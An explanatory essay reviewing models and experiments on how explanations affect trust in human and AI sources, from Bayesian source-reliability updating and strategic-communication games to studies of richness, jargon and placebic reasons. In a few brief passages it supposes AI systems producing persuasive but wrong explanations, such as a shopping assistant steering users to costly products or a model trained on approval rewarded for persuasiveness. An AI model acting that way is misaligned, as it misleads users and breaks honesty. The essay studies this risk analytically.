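A surveyor you have never met looks at a crack in your wall and tells you it is harmless. You think there is a 50% chance that he is reliable, and that if he isn't, he answers at random and would call the crack harmless half the time. If you were already 80% sure that the crack was harmless, your confidence should rise to 92%, and the probability that he is reliable should rise to 62%. If you were only 10% sure, your confidence should rise to 25%, but the probability that he is reliable should fall to 17%. In general, a source becomes more credible when *h*, the probability you gave the claim beforehand, is greater than *a*, the probability that a randomiser would affirm it.

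This model leaves out explanations, but they are easy to add. Suppose you had no opinion about whether the crack was harmless, so the surveyor's word alone raises your confidence that it is to 75% and leaves the probability that he is reliable at 50%. He then explains that the crack is only in the plaster and that it opens and closes with the seasons. You cannot check this, but it sounds plausible. Assume that a reliable surveyor would give such a plausible explanation 90% of the time and a randomiser 10% of the time, whether or not the crack is harmless. The probability that he is reliable then rises to 90%, and your confidence that the crack is harmless rises to 95%. The explanation raises your confidence in the claim only because it is evidence that the surveyor is reliable.

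The result depends heavily on the 10%. If the sender is instead a language model that writes a plausible explanation 90% of the time whether or not it is reliable on the subject, the correct figures stay at 75% and 50%. A user who judges the model as he would a surveyor still arrives at 95% and 90%. A plausible explanation is evidence of competence when bluffing is difficult, as it is for most people who know nothing about walls, but not when the sender can produce plausible text on any subject with no more effort than a correct answer takes.

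Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows for sources of any accuracy, including those that are usually wrong. The receiver gives a weight to each possible accuracy, from 0 to 100%. If the weighted average is *M*, an affirming report multiplies the odds on the claim by *M* / (1 − *M*). He also multiplies the weight on each possible accuracy *x* by *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*), where *h* is his probability for the claim before the report. This is the chance that a source of that accuracy would have affirmed the claim. *M* therefore rises whenever the source affirms something he already thinks more likely than not.

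This can make a source seem to confirm itself. Suppose the receiver starts with no opinion on the claim and mild trust in the source. He gives each possible accuracy from 0% to 100% a weight proportional to that accuracy, so his average estimate is 67%. The source affirms the claim three times, and he updates after each report without keeping a record of earlier ones. He ends up 90% sure of the claim, and his average estimate of the source's accuracy rises to 75%, although nobody has checked the claim. From the second report on, he judges the source against a belief he got from that source. If he kept a record of the reports and calculated from all three together, he would arrive at 80% and 73%. That calculation is correct given his starting beliefs, but he would get the same figures if the claim were false and the source had been wrong all three times.

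In simulations with ten successive reports, receivers using either model ended up barely more accurate than receivers who never revised their initial trust. With either model, receivers could not discover that a source was systematically wrong unless they had good prior information about the claim. Joint updating is a reasonable response to ignorance, but a receiver who learns whether past answers were correct has a much better basis for judging reliability.

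People nevertheless seem to update in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that in simple scenarios, people's opinion of a source affected how they judged its message, and the message's content changed their opinion of the source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also report experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their judgments of a source's reliability.

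### Senders who want to be believed

An unreliable source in these models has no aims, but a salesman does, and he will choose his explanations for their effect. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of this problem. In its model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message affects them only through that action, and the receiver knows what the sender wants.

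For example, a contractor knows what a repair should cost, while the owner knows only that every amount from £0 to £10,000 is equally likely. The owner wants to budget exactly what the repair should cost, but the contractor wants her to budget £1,000 more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they prefer. If she believed the exact figures he gave, he would add £1,000 to each. She would learn to subtract it, and he would then add more, so exact figures cannot stay informative.

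He can still credibly tell her whether the repair is small (under £3,000) or large. She then budgets £1,500 or £6,500, the average cost in each range. If the repair costs exactly £3,000, he would like her to budget £4,000, which is equally far from both amounts, so he has no reason to prefer either message. If it costs less, he does best by calling it small, and if it costs more, by calling it large. If he wanted only £500 extra, he could credibly tell her which of three price ranges the cost falls in. If he wanted £2,500 extra or more, she could learn nothing from him.

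Crawford and Sobel show that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium (a stable pair of strategies) reveals only the range into which his information falls. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

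In the extreme case, the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. Messages that take no effort to send then carry no information about the truth, as Hasida explains in *Issues in Communication Game*. Signals that are hard to send can still be informative. In the standard example, an employer can learn something from a worker's education because acquiring it takes competence and effort. A human expert's explanation works a little like this because it is hard to give without the relevant knowledge, but an explanation that a machine writes in a second may not.

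Messages can also be informative because the receiver can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older line of models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie, because what they disclose is verifiable. A contractor who must show his supplier's itemised invoice is closer to the senders in these older models. An explanation may fit either approach, depending on whether it contains anything the receiver can verify.

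This matters even if AI systems have no wishes of their own. A company that earns commission on sales may want its shopping assistant to recommend expensive products. A developer who trains a system on users' approval may end up rewarding explanations for being persuasive, whether or not the answers are right.

According to Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. These mechanisms assess both competence and honesty, but honesty is the greater problem, because other people are on average no more mistaken than we are, while their interests rarely match ours exactly. Vigilance is compatible with trust, just as we can walk close to strangers on a crowded street without worrying because we are all watching where the others are going.

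Some psychologists argue instead that people accept what they hear automatically and examine it only afterwards. In one experiment, participants read invented definitions such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false definitions as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. In a later experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

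Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that people look out for deception but argues that they rarely detect it. Research on lie detection has found few outward signs of lying, and those are weak. Carefully checking a claim against what one already knows may work well, but it takes effort and people seldom do it. On this view, human testimony is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest, and vigilance filters out only a little deception.

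This disagreement matters for AI systems because it concerns what makes ordinary trust in explanations reasonable. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people have some protection against any new sender, but if Michaelian is right, they have been relying largely on the honesty of other humans, which gives them no assurance about a machine or the company that operates it. Even effective vigilance might not help much, because checking an explanation against existing beliefs will not stop a false one that fits them.

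Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, turn vigilance about motives into a Bayesian calculation. The speaker weighs the listener's benefit from an action *a* against his own:

*R*(*a*) = λ*R*<sub>listener</sub>(*a*) + (1 − λ)*R*<sub>speaker</sub>(*a*)

At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about himself. He tends to choose the statement that leads to the action with the higher combined reward. The listener knows this, so she compares how likely he would be to make the statement if the action were good for her with how likely he would be to make it if the action were not. In simulations, a listener who believed that λ was 0 ignored the recommendation completely, while an altruistic speaker remained credible even when he stood to gain.

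For example, suppose half of all credit cards are good for you. A helpful adviser recommends only good ones, while a selfish adviser recommends any card that pays him a bonus. If you are 80% sure that the adviser is helpful, his recommendation should raise your confidence that a bonus-paying card is good from 50% to 83%. If you are only 20% sure, it should raise your confidence to 56%.

To test the model, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to imagine that someone had recommended a credit card to them. The adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and received a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card less favourably as the bonus grew and more favourably when they considered the adviser altruistic. With a stranger, some ratings fell below neutral, which suggests that participants suspected the card was bad for them. However,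 the scenarios were imaginary, and everyone rated every bonus in turn, which made it obvious that the bonus was supposed to matter. Participants also knew how much the adviser would earn, whereas people who ask an AI system for advice often don't know who profits from the answer.

### Trust that depends on trustworthiness

A receiver might have reasonable beliefs about a sender's reliability and motives and still trust it because of something other than its trustworthiness. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues address this concern by defining trust as warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. They add that trust is always in a particular "contract", meaning something the user expects of the system. For example, a loan officer may have good reason to trust a program not to use applicants' race but no reason to trust its accuracy.

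In their account, trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand how the system really reasons and find that this matches her idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. An explanation that merely sounds right meets only half of the requirement for intrinsic trust, because it matches the user's idea of good reasoning but may misdescribe the system's.

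The causal condition can conflict with the likelihood-ratio condition. In the polished-interface example, the likelihood ratio is above 1, so a user who knows nothing else should become a little more confident, even though her trust is unwarranted under the causal definition. The definition seems too strict as a rule for what to believe about a system today, since indirect evidence also counts, but it is a better guide to what one can safely depend on. Once developers notice that users trust polished interfaces, the makers of bad systems will add them too, and the likelihood ratio will fall towards 1. The same could happen with fluent explanations.

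*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is an attitude that users have to grant. Trust depends partly on the system's qualities and partly on the wider setting in which people develop and use the system. Making a system more trustworthy will therefore not automatically make people trust it more, even if its explanations are accurate.

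### Explanations that let the receiver check the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue for a more demanding condition, that explanations supporting decisions are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They measure success by *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. The AI is asked whether a route connects the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, as in this one, finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. A wrong "yes" can never come with a valid route, so in the likelihood ratio P(*E* | wrong) is zero, and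 a single valid route justifies complete confidence regardless of the system's reliability or motives.

A system that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its explanations. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time but gives explanations that users can check perfectly. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's answer in the 10% of cases where it is right and answer the rest herself, for a total accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

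Checking an explanation can often confirm the AI's answer but not refute it. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another route. A small change to the question can also make the same kind of explanation insufficient. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest and draws only the route to that exit, the user cannot tell whether another is nearer without seeing the shortest routes to all three.

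Most explanations in this field let the receiver check much less. A program might classify a film review as positive and highlight the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The receiver can check that the phrases are in the review and are positive, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible. For predictions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation could prove the prediction correct, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

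Fok and Weld support the argument with a list of 29 published tests of AI explanations. In five of them, the explanations let people verify answers, and all five found complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not find it, and in the remaining three, showing people the AI's answer and stated confidence was enough to achieve it without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The tasks also differed in many ways besides verifiability. The successful ones included mazes and trivia questions, which have clear right answers, while many of the others involved predicting human behaviour.

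They also argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The AI may have solved the maze by a method unrelated to the line it drew, but the line is just as easy to check. Faithfulness is more useful for finding faults in a system or learning how it tends to behave over time.

Still, an explanation can justify more confidence without letting the user verify the answer. In the opening example, convincing explanations accompanied 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and they helped the user considerably even though the user couldn't prove any answer right. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, and also for explanations that expose an obvious error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that depends on a mark outside the lung. They think explanations rarely expose such errors because AI systems often make mistakes for credible reasons.

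Jacovi and colleagues describe another way an explanation can help without verifying an answer. A program that assesses loan applications might be right only half the time overall, but 90% of the time for one half of the applicants and 10% for the other. A loan officer who learns this from an explanation of the program's general behaviour can follow the program for the first group and do the opposite for the second. She will then be right 90% of the time, although the program is no more accurate than before and she has not checked a single decision.

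### Confidence without an explanation

A good track record can justify confidence without an explanation. The 70% in the opening example was already a track record, and the explanations only adjusted it. Fok and Weld give the case of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, deferring to the system is sensible, even if the system's answer turns out to be wrong.

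Explanations should make little difference with such a system. Suppose that unconvincing explanations accompany 10% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. An unconvincing explanation then divides the odds that the answer is right by seven, but this lowers the user's confidence only from 99.999% to about 99.993%, so she should still accept the answer.

A track record has two limitations that an explanation might overcome. First, it gives the same confidence in every answer, so that confidence can be well calibrated without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Fok and Weld point out that someone who defers on past performance alone can never do better than the system. Second, the record has to be long enough and come from the right kind of cases. Establishing with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000 tests, even if the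 system makes no errors.

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in how someone evaluated the system. If a medical program did well on cases similar to those in its training data, that record is a poor guide to how well it will do on a patient with features that were rare in that data. The user may not know that her patient has such features. An explanation could then be useful, even if it proves nothing about the diagnosis, if it correctly shows her that the program is relying on one of those rare features.

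## Experiments with explanations between people

People become more confident in a claim after explaining it themselves, even without new evidence. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments on this effect in 1991. Typically, participants explained why some event might happen, and then rated it as more likely than people who had not explained it. Koehler argued that explaining a claim requires treating it as true for a while, and that people then tend to see the evidence from that point of view.

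In a classic experiment, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980, *Perseverance of Social Theories*) gave participants two case studies suggesting either that people who take risks make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of the relationship. The researchers then revealed that they had invented the cases. Participants still believed in the relationship, and those who had explained it believed in it more strongly.

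Anderson and Sechler (1986) found that explaining how risk-taking and skill might be related was enough to change people's estimates of the relationship. The effect is dependable enough that researchers use it to create beliefs for other experiments. In *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, Anderson and Kellam (1992) had participants explain a hypothetical relationship to give them an initial belief, then tested how they evaluated new data.

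The added confidence in these experiments is unwarranted. A bold firefighter may reach people sooner, and a cautious one may be less likely to get trapped, so people can easily explain either relationship whether or not it exists. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 1, so confidence should not change. It probably changes because the arguments people have just thought of come to mind more easily than the arguments against. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance* describes a test of this idea, in which participants read firefighter cases and later wrote explanations of both possible relationships. The arguments that came to mind most easily followed the same pattern as the beliefs that had survived the debriefing. Anderson and Sechler also found that having people explain the opposite relationship as well remedied the problem.

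### Receiving an explanation from someone else

The firefighter participants persuaded themselves, but a patient or a user of an AI system usually gets the explanation from someone or something else, and can also ask whether the sender knows the subject. Tešić and Hahn studied this situation in five online experiments, all on the same five topics: the end of the Black Death, China's one-child policy, how doctors catch Ebola, Swiss neutrality in the Second World War, and how vaccines work. Participants read a claim about each topic, with or without an explanation, and rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100.

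Experiment 1 presented each claim without a named speaker. In Experiments 2 and 3, a character in a dialogue made each claim. In one dialogue, Dave makes a claim to Jimmy about quarantines and the Black Death. In the version with an explanation, Jimmy asks "How so?" and Dave replies that people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Experiments 4 and 5 also varied whether Dave was a senior researcher on pandemics or a high school student doing a project.

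| Experiment | Participants rating confidence | Speaker | Claim alone | Claim with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | None | 58.9 | 70.0 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 52 | Character in a dialogue | 51.0 | 61.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 60 | Character in a dialogue | 53.8 | 69.6 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 81 | Expert | 67.3 | 73.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 80 | Novice | 48.5 | 60.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 478 | Expert | 64.8 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
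| 5 | 481 | Novice | 49.0 | 60.3 | 11.3 |

An explanation raised confidence every time. The published test statistics imply that the gaps in the first three experiments were about 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations of participants' average ratings. Experiment 3 had the largest of these gaps but compared only 60 people, so the 11-point gap in Experiment 1 is a better guide than the 16-point gap in Experiment 3.

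Explaining the claim also made Dave seem more reliable. In Experiment 2, participants rated his reliability as a source at 45.0 when he only made the claim and 58.4 when he explained it. They rated both the claim and Dave, and might have set the second slider to match the first, so in Experiment 3 each person rated only one of the two. Dave's reliability rating still rose with an explanation, from 52.5 to 62.7.

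### Does the explanation work through the speaker's reliability?

Tešić and Hahn suspected that the explanation made Dave seem more reliable, and that this made his claim more believable. They tested this on the data from Experiment 2 with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Once they accounted for the reliability ratings, the explanation had no detectable effect of its own on confidence. They estimated that about 90% of its effect passed through perceived reliability.

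The explanation raised reliability by 13.4 points and confidence by 10.7 points. The 90% figure implies that each extra point of reliability went with about 0.72 extra points of confidence. Multiplying 13.4 by 0.72 gives 9.6 points, which is about 90% of the rise in confidence.

The 0.72 is the weak part, because the researchers randomly assigned who got an explanation, but not how reliable each participant would find Dave. People who rated him higher may have been more confident for some other reason, such as already believing the claim. The data also fit the reverse influence, in which greater confidence in the claim raised Dave's rating, because people think better of a source that says something plausible, as the models of joint updating predict. If the two ratings varied by similar amounts, the same calculation in reverse would attribute more than half of the rise in reliability to the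 rise in confidence.

In Experiment 4, the researchers did decide at random whether Dave was an expert. Participants were 18.8 points more confident in a bare claim from an expert than in the same claim from a novice, and 12.8 points more confident when both gave the explanation. So a speaker's apparent expertise affects confidence, and Experiment 3 showed that explaining raises perceived reliability. Together, these results don't show that 90% of the explanation's effect comes through perceived reliability. Some of it may come from the content, which could make the claim more plausible whoever said it. Experiment 1 found a rise of similar size with no named speaker, although participants may have imagined one.

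In Experiment 4, the explanation seemed to help the novice more than the expert, but the sample was too small to establish the difference. Experiment 5 repeated the design with 959 people and confirmed it: the explanation added 11.3 points for the novice and 5.2 for the expert. This would make sense if listeners use an explanation partly to judge whether the speaker knows the subject, since they already know that an expert does. Ratings for the expert also started higher and had less room to rise. That is probably not the whole reason, because if the average ratings are treated as probabilities, the explanation still raised the odds on the claim more for the novice (about 1.6 times) than for the expert (about 1.3 times).

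A novice who explained his claim scored 60.3, not far below the 64.8 of an expert who merely asserted it. An explanation can therefore partly substitute for credentials, and it may also lead people to trust the speaker on other questions. Tešić and Hahn cite a 2016 study by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in which people were more willing to defer to someone on further questions in a field if that person had explained one fact in it more deeply.

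Participants' prior knowledge also mattered. Many knew how vaccines work and gave high ratings with or without the explanation. In Experiment 3, the speaker on vaccines seemed slightly less reliable to participants when he explained his claim. Of the 30 people who saw only the claim, 11 wrote that it matched what they knew, and those 11 rated his reliability at 86 on average. Only 6 of the 31 who saw the explanation wrote this, and their average rating was about the same. The reversal may therefore simply reflect how many people in each group mentioned their own knowledge. The effect of explaining was clearer for Swiss neutrality and the one-child policy, where participants reported no prior familiarity. Tešić and Hahn did not measure prior knowledge directly, but earlier research also suggests that explanations have little effect on people who already hold a strong opinion.

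Lay participants in an earlier study had rated all five explanations highly, with averages between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7. Tešić and Hahn did not compare explanations of true claims with explanations of false ones, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the added confidence was warranted.

### Right answers, wrong answers and rich explanations

Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, used 15 financial problems, each with either an objectively correct answer or one on which financial economists broadly agree. One problem is whether savings that earn 2.5% interest will buy more or less after a year of 3% inflation. Another is whether actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments, earn more after fees than passive funds, which follow the market.

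In the first stage, 466 Americans answered the questions and recorded a spoken explanation of each answer. They could win a bonus if a later listener answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. This produced 6,910 recordings with a median length of 26 seconds. In the second stage, 1,103 other people answered the same questions, learned what one of the speakers had answered, and for most questions also heard that speaker's explanation. They then answered again.

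Seeing only another person's answer raised listeners' accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, from 55.4% to 59.5%. Seeing the answer and hearing the explanation raised it by 7.5 points, from 55.2% to 62.7%. All of the extra benefit came from listeners who had started with a wrong answer and met a speaker with the right one. They switched to the right answer 42.8% of the time when they saw only the answer and 55.8% when they also heard the explanation. Listeners who started with the right answer and met a speaker with a wrong one switched about equally often in both conditions (23.1% and 22.9%).

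Explanations therefore improved discrimination, because listeners accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. On average, though, hearing a bad argument did not make listeners more likely to reject a wrong answer. The two groups of listeners also differed, since those who started with the right answer presumably knew more about the question, but the gap widened slightly when Graeber and colleagues allowed for differences between listeners.

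The researchers then tested what listeners were responding to. Telling them the speaker's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 made no significant difference, so an explanation must convey something other than that number. Another group read transcripts instead of listening. Among those who had started out wrong, the transcripts raised the share who switched to the right answer by 8.1 percentage points, about 62% of the effect of the recordings. Most of the effect therefore came from the words, and the rest from the voice. Listeners were also more likely to follow men and more educated speakers, and less likely to follow Black speakers, although nobody had told them the speakers' backgrounds. These differences explained almost none of the gap between right and wrong answers.

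The words contained useful evidence. The researchers classified each explanation by its best argument. A *sound* argument has true premises that support the conclusion, while a *fallacious* one is relevant but has a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow.

| Best argument in the explanation | Speaker right, listener initially wrong | Speaker wrong, listener initially right |
|---|---|---|
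| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% |

In these disagreements, speakers gave a sound argument about 12 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong, so a listener who could recognise a sound argument would have had very strong evidence that the speaker was right. But differences in the type of argument accounted for at most 25% of the gap in switching, which suggests that listeners made limited use of this evidence.

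The question about funds shows why. Of the explanations for the wrong answer, 57.2% argued that active managers can react quickly to the market. This argument sounds sensible, and it raised switching to the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points compared with seeing the answer alone. The argument that passive funds aim for long-term growth had a similarly large effect in favour of the right answer. Graeber and colleagues class that argument as fallacious too in their 2025 appendix, so some listeners adopted the right answer for a bad reason.

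*Richness* was a much better predictor of whether listeners would follow a speaker. The researchers define a rich explanation as detailed, logically structured, nuanced and suited to its context, and a sparse one as basic, vague or disorganised. GPT-4 scored every transcript for richness from 0 to 10. Explanations of right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than explanations of wrong ones. For each additional standard deviation of richness, listeners adopted the speaker's answer 11.8 percentage points more often. Multiplying these two figures gives about 9 points, compared with a total gap of about 13 points between the effects on right and wrong answers. The researchers themselves estimate that richness explains around 60% of the gap.

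In a 2026 revision, Graeber and colleagues report a further experiment that makes it less likely that listeners follow rich explanations because they contain better arguments. They varied the richness of the wording but kept the arguments the same, as judged by independent annotators, and listeners still followed the richer versions more often. They also write that richness has this effect whether or not the answer is right. In another 2026 version, they are more cautious about the overall benefit and write that explanations "somewhat" improve average accuracy.

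Tešić and Hahn took their five topics from a study by Zemla and colleagues, which the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* discusses. In a controlled follow-up, Zemla's participants also preferred fuller explanations, favoring those that combined two causal mechanisms over those with only one.

Listeners in the financial experiment seem to have assumed that people who can explain something richly are probably right about it. This rule of thumb worked because speakers with wrong answers tended to give less rich explanations. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and they mention conspiracy theories, whose explanations are often very rich.

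### Bad explanations and missing ones

If a good explanation makes the speaker seem more reliable, a bad one should make them seem less so. Clegg, Kurkul and Corriveau (2019), in *Trust me, I'm a competent expert*, tested this with 131 children aged three to seven. The children saw two people on a computer screen, a scientist in a lab coat who "knows all about living things" and a girl who knows about shops. Both first explained features of unfamiliar objects equally well, and the children chose whose explanation to accept. All age groups except the three-year-olds preferred the scientist.

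The two then explained facts about nature. For about half of the children, the scientist gave circular explanations, such as that polar bears have white fur because their fur is white, while the girl explained that white fur helps them hide. For the other children, the girl gave the circular explanations. When the scientist's explanations were circular, children chose her less often, by an average of 0.5 times among four-year-olds, 1.3 among five-year-olds and 1.9 among seven-year-olds. The seven-year-olds ended up choosing her an average of only 0.6 times in four questions, compared with the two expected from choosing at random. The three-year-olds' choices did not change.

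A child who prefers the girl's account of polar bears may just be choosing the better explanation, so these choices don't quite measure trust in the scientist. The last stage is a better test, because both people again gave equally good explanations of unfamiliar objects. Only the five-year-olds still trusted the scientist significantly less than at the start, and even they chose her more often than chance. The seven-year-olds (only 17 children) seem to have held her poor explanations against her only while she was giving them. That may be reasonable, since someone who explains polar bears badly could still be right about a metal hook.

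Technical language can hide circular explanations that would be easy to spot in simple words. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) reports on a study with 6,700 participants in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and a doctoral student tested whether jargon makes scientific explanations more satisfying. Technical terms made the explanations harder to understand, and Lombrozo concludes that jargon "can support illusions of understanding". Weisberg and colleagues (2008) had found that non-experts were more satisfied with bad explanations of psychological findings when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. Tešić and Hahn suggest that the neuroscience made the explanations seem to come from a reliable source. They didn't test this, but it fits their finding that apparent expertise raises confidence.

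People can feel that they understand something even without receiving an explanation. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told participants about unfamiliar natural phenomena. Some were told that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not yet understand it. Neither group saw an explanation, but participants rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon.

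This borrowed feeling of understanding disappeared when participants learned that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb take this as evidence that people fail to separate what they know from what others in their community know. In further experiments, they ruled out some other possibilities, such as participants inferring that a phenomenon must be easy to understand if scientists understood it. However, they measured the feeling of understanding rather than belief in a claim, so their result does not show that people would also become more confident in what the scientists said.

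### From human senders to machines

Some of these effects should carry over to machines because they depend mostly on the receiver. Tešić and Hahn found an effect without a named speaker, and Graeber and colleagues found one with written transcripts, so neither a person nor a voice is necessary. A user who reads an AI system's argument and repeats it to herself may also persuade herself, much as participants in the firefighter study did.

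The benefit to accuracy is less likely to carry over to AI, because it depended on the senders. Human speakers with wrong answers gave less rich explanations, whereas a language model may explain a wrong answer as richly as a right one. If it does, and if people respond to richness as they did in the financial experiment, closing the richness gap of 0.76 standard deviations would raise how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one from 23% to about 32%. The 32% figure is only an extrapolation.

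It is also unclear whether people would treat an AI system more like the expert or the novice in Tešić and Hahn's dialogues. Based on the results, its explanations should add a lot of confidence if people doubt it, but little if they already think highly of it. Some users may see it as an expert on vaccines but a novice on their own family. The dialogues don't show how people would see an AI system, because participants judged a fictional person from a few lines of text and never found out whether he was right.

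The children in Clegg's study heard a good explanation and a circular one side by side, so they could compare them. A chatbot user usually sees only one explanation and may not notice what is missing from it.

People can feel that they understand something because others can explain it to them. This feeling depends on having access to the explanation, so it might be stronger with AI systems. A person with a chatbot on her phone can ask it to explain almost anything, and may feel that she understands things she has never asked about. Sloman and Rabb's participants were thinking of scientists, so testing this would require repeating the experiment with an AI system.

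## Experiments with classifiers, recommenders and other decision aids

How much a machine's explanations can add may depend on what people already think of it. In an early set of experiments by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students at Cameron University viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave them its own answer. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who had this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

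Engineers at the time worried that people ignored useful machines and relied too much on bad ones. Explanations seemed like a way to solve the first problem, but they could also make the second worse, because the students' trust and reliance rose even when they weren't warranted. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes may make each mistake easier to forgive, but it doesn't show how often they happen. To decide when to follow the aid, a student would need to know which kinds of slide lead to errors and be able to recognise one.

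Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, raised the same question with less at stake. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) studied MovieLens, a website that predicts how much a user will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They showed 78 users a hypothetical recommendation with 21 different explanations and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings was the most persuasive, and a statement of how often the site had been right did almost as well. Some explanations, including a more complicated graph of similar users' ratings, did worse than giving no explanation.

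Persuading someone to see a film is different from helping them choose a good one. In a second experiment, Herlocker and colleagues could not establish that explanations improved users' choices, although most users wanted the explanations.

### Too much detail, no content, and odd reasons

The complicated graph suggested that more information is not always better. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested this with 103 students on an online course. The students had marked each other's work, and software had adjusted the marks to correct for biased markers. One group saw only the resulting grade. A second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw all of this plus the original marks and the adjustment made to them.

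The differences appeared among students whose grade was lower than they had expected. With no explanation, they trusted the system less than other students did. Explaining the procedure restored their trust, but also showing them their original marks lowered it again. This may have happened because students who saw that the software had lowered their marks had something specific to object to, rather than because they were overloaded with information, as designers often assume. If so, whether the loss of trust was a bad outcome depends on whether their objections were justified.

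A reason can persuade people even when it contains no information. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*), a researcher approached 120 people at a photocopier and asked to go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed when she added that she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when she added only that she had to make copies, which is true of anyone using a photocopier. When she had twenty pages, 24% agreed whether or not she gave this empty reason, and 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush.

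Letting somebody copy five pages doesn't require believing anything, so the photocopier result is weak evidence about trust in a machine. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied trust in an app that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into groups that got no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and found that empty explanations could produce levels of trust similar to those from real ones. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the two. The photocopier results also suggest that empty reasons might stop working when complying takes more effort, and following one meal suggestion takes very little.

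Explanations with content can put people off if the content looks wrong. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 photographs that a system had labelled as cats or dogs. The labels were 95% correct for some students and 70% correct for the others. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw red boxes marking the areas that had supposedly determined the label. The boxes covered either sensible features, such as eyes, ears and paws, or patches of background and nondescript fur. There was no real classifier. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed on which ones made sense.

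The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, students who had seen the odd boxes expected less of the system than students who had seen no boxes, although both groups had watched it make the same number of mistakes. Sensible boxes did not detectably raise students' expectations compared with labels alone.

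Each combination of accuracy and explanation had only about ten students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from sensible boxes. Those boxes may also have had little to add, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog. The students could see every error and judged the system's accuracy fairly well without help. The effect of the odd boxes is more striking because it went against this evidence.

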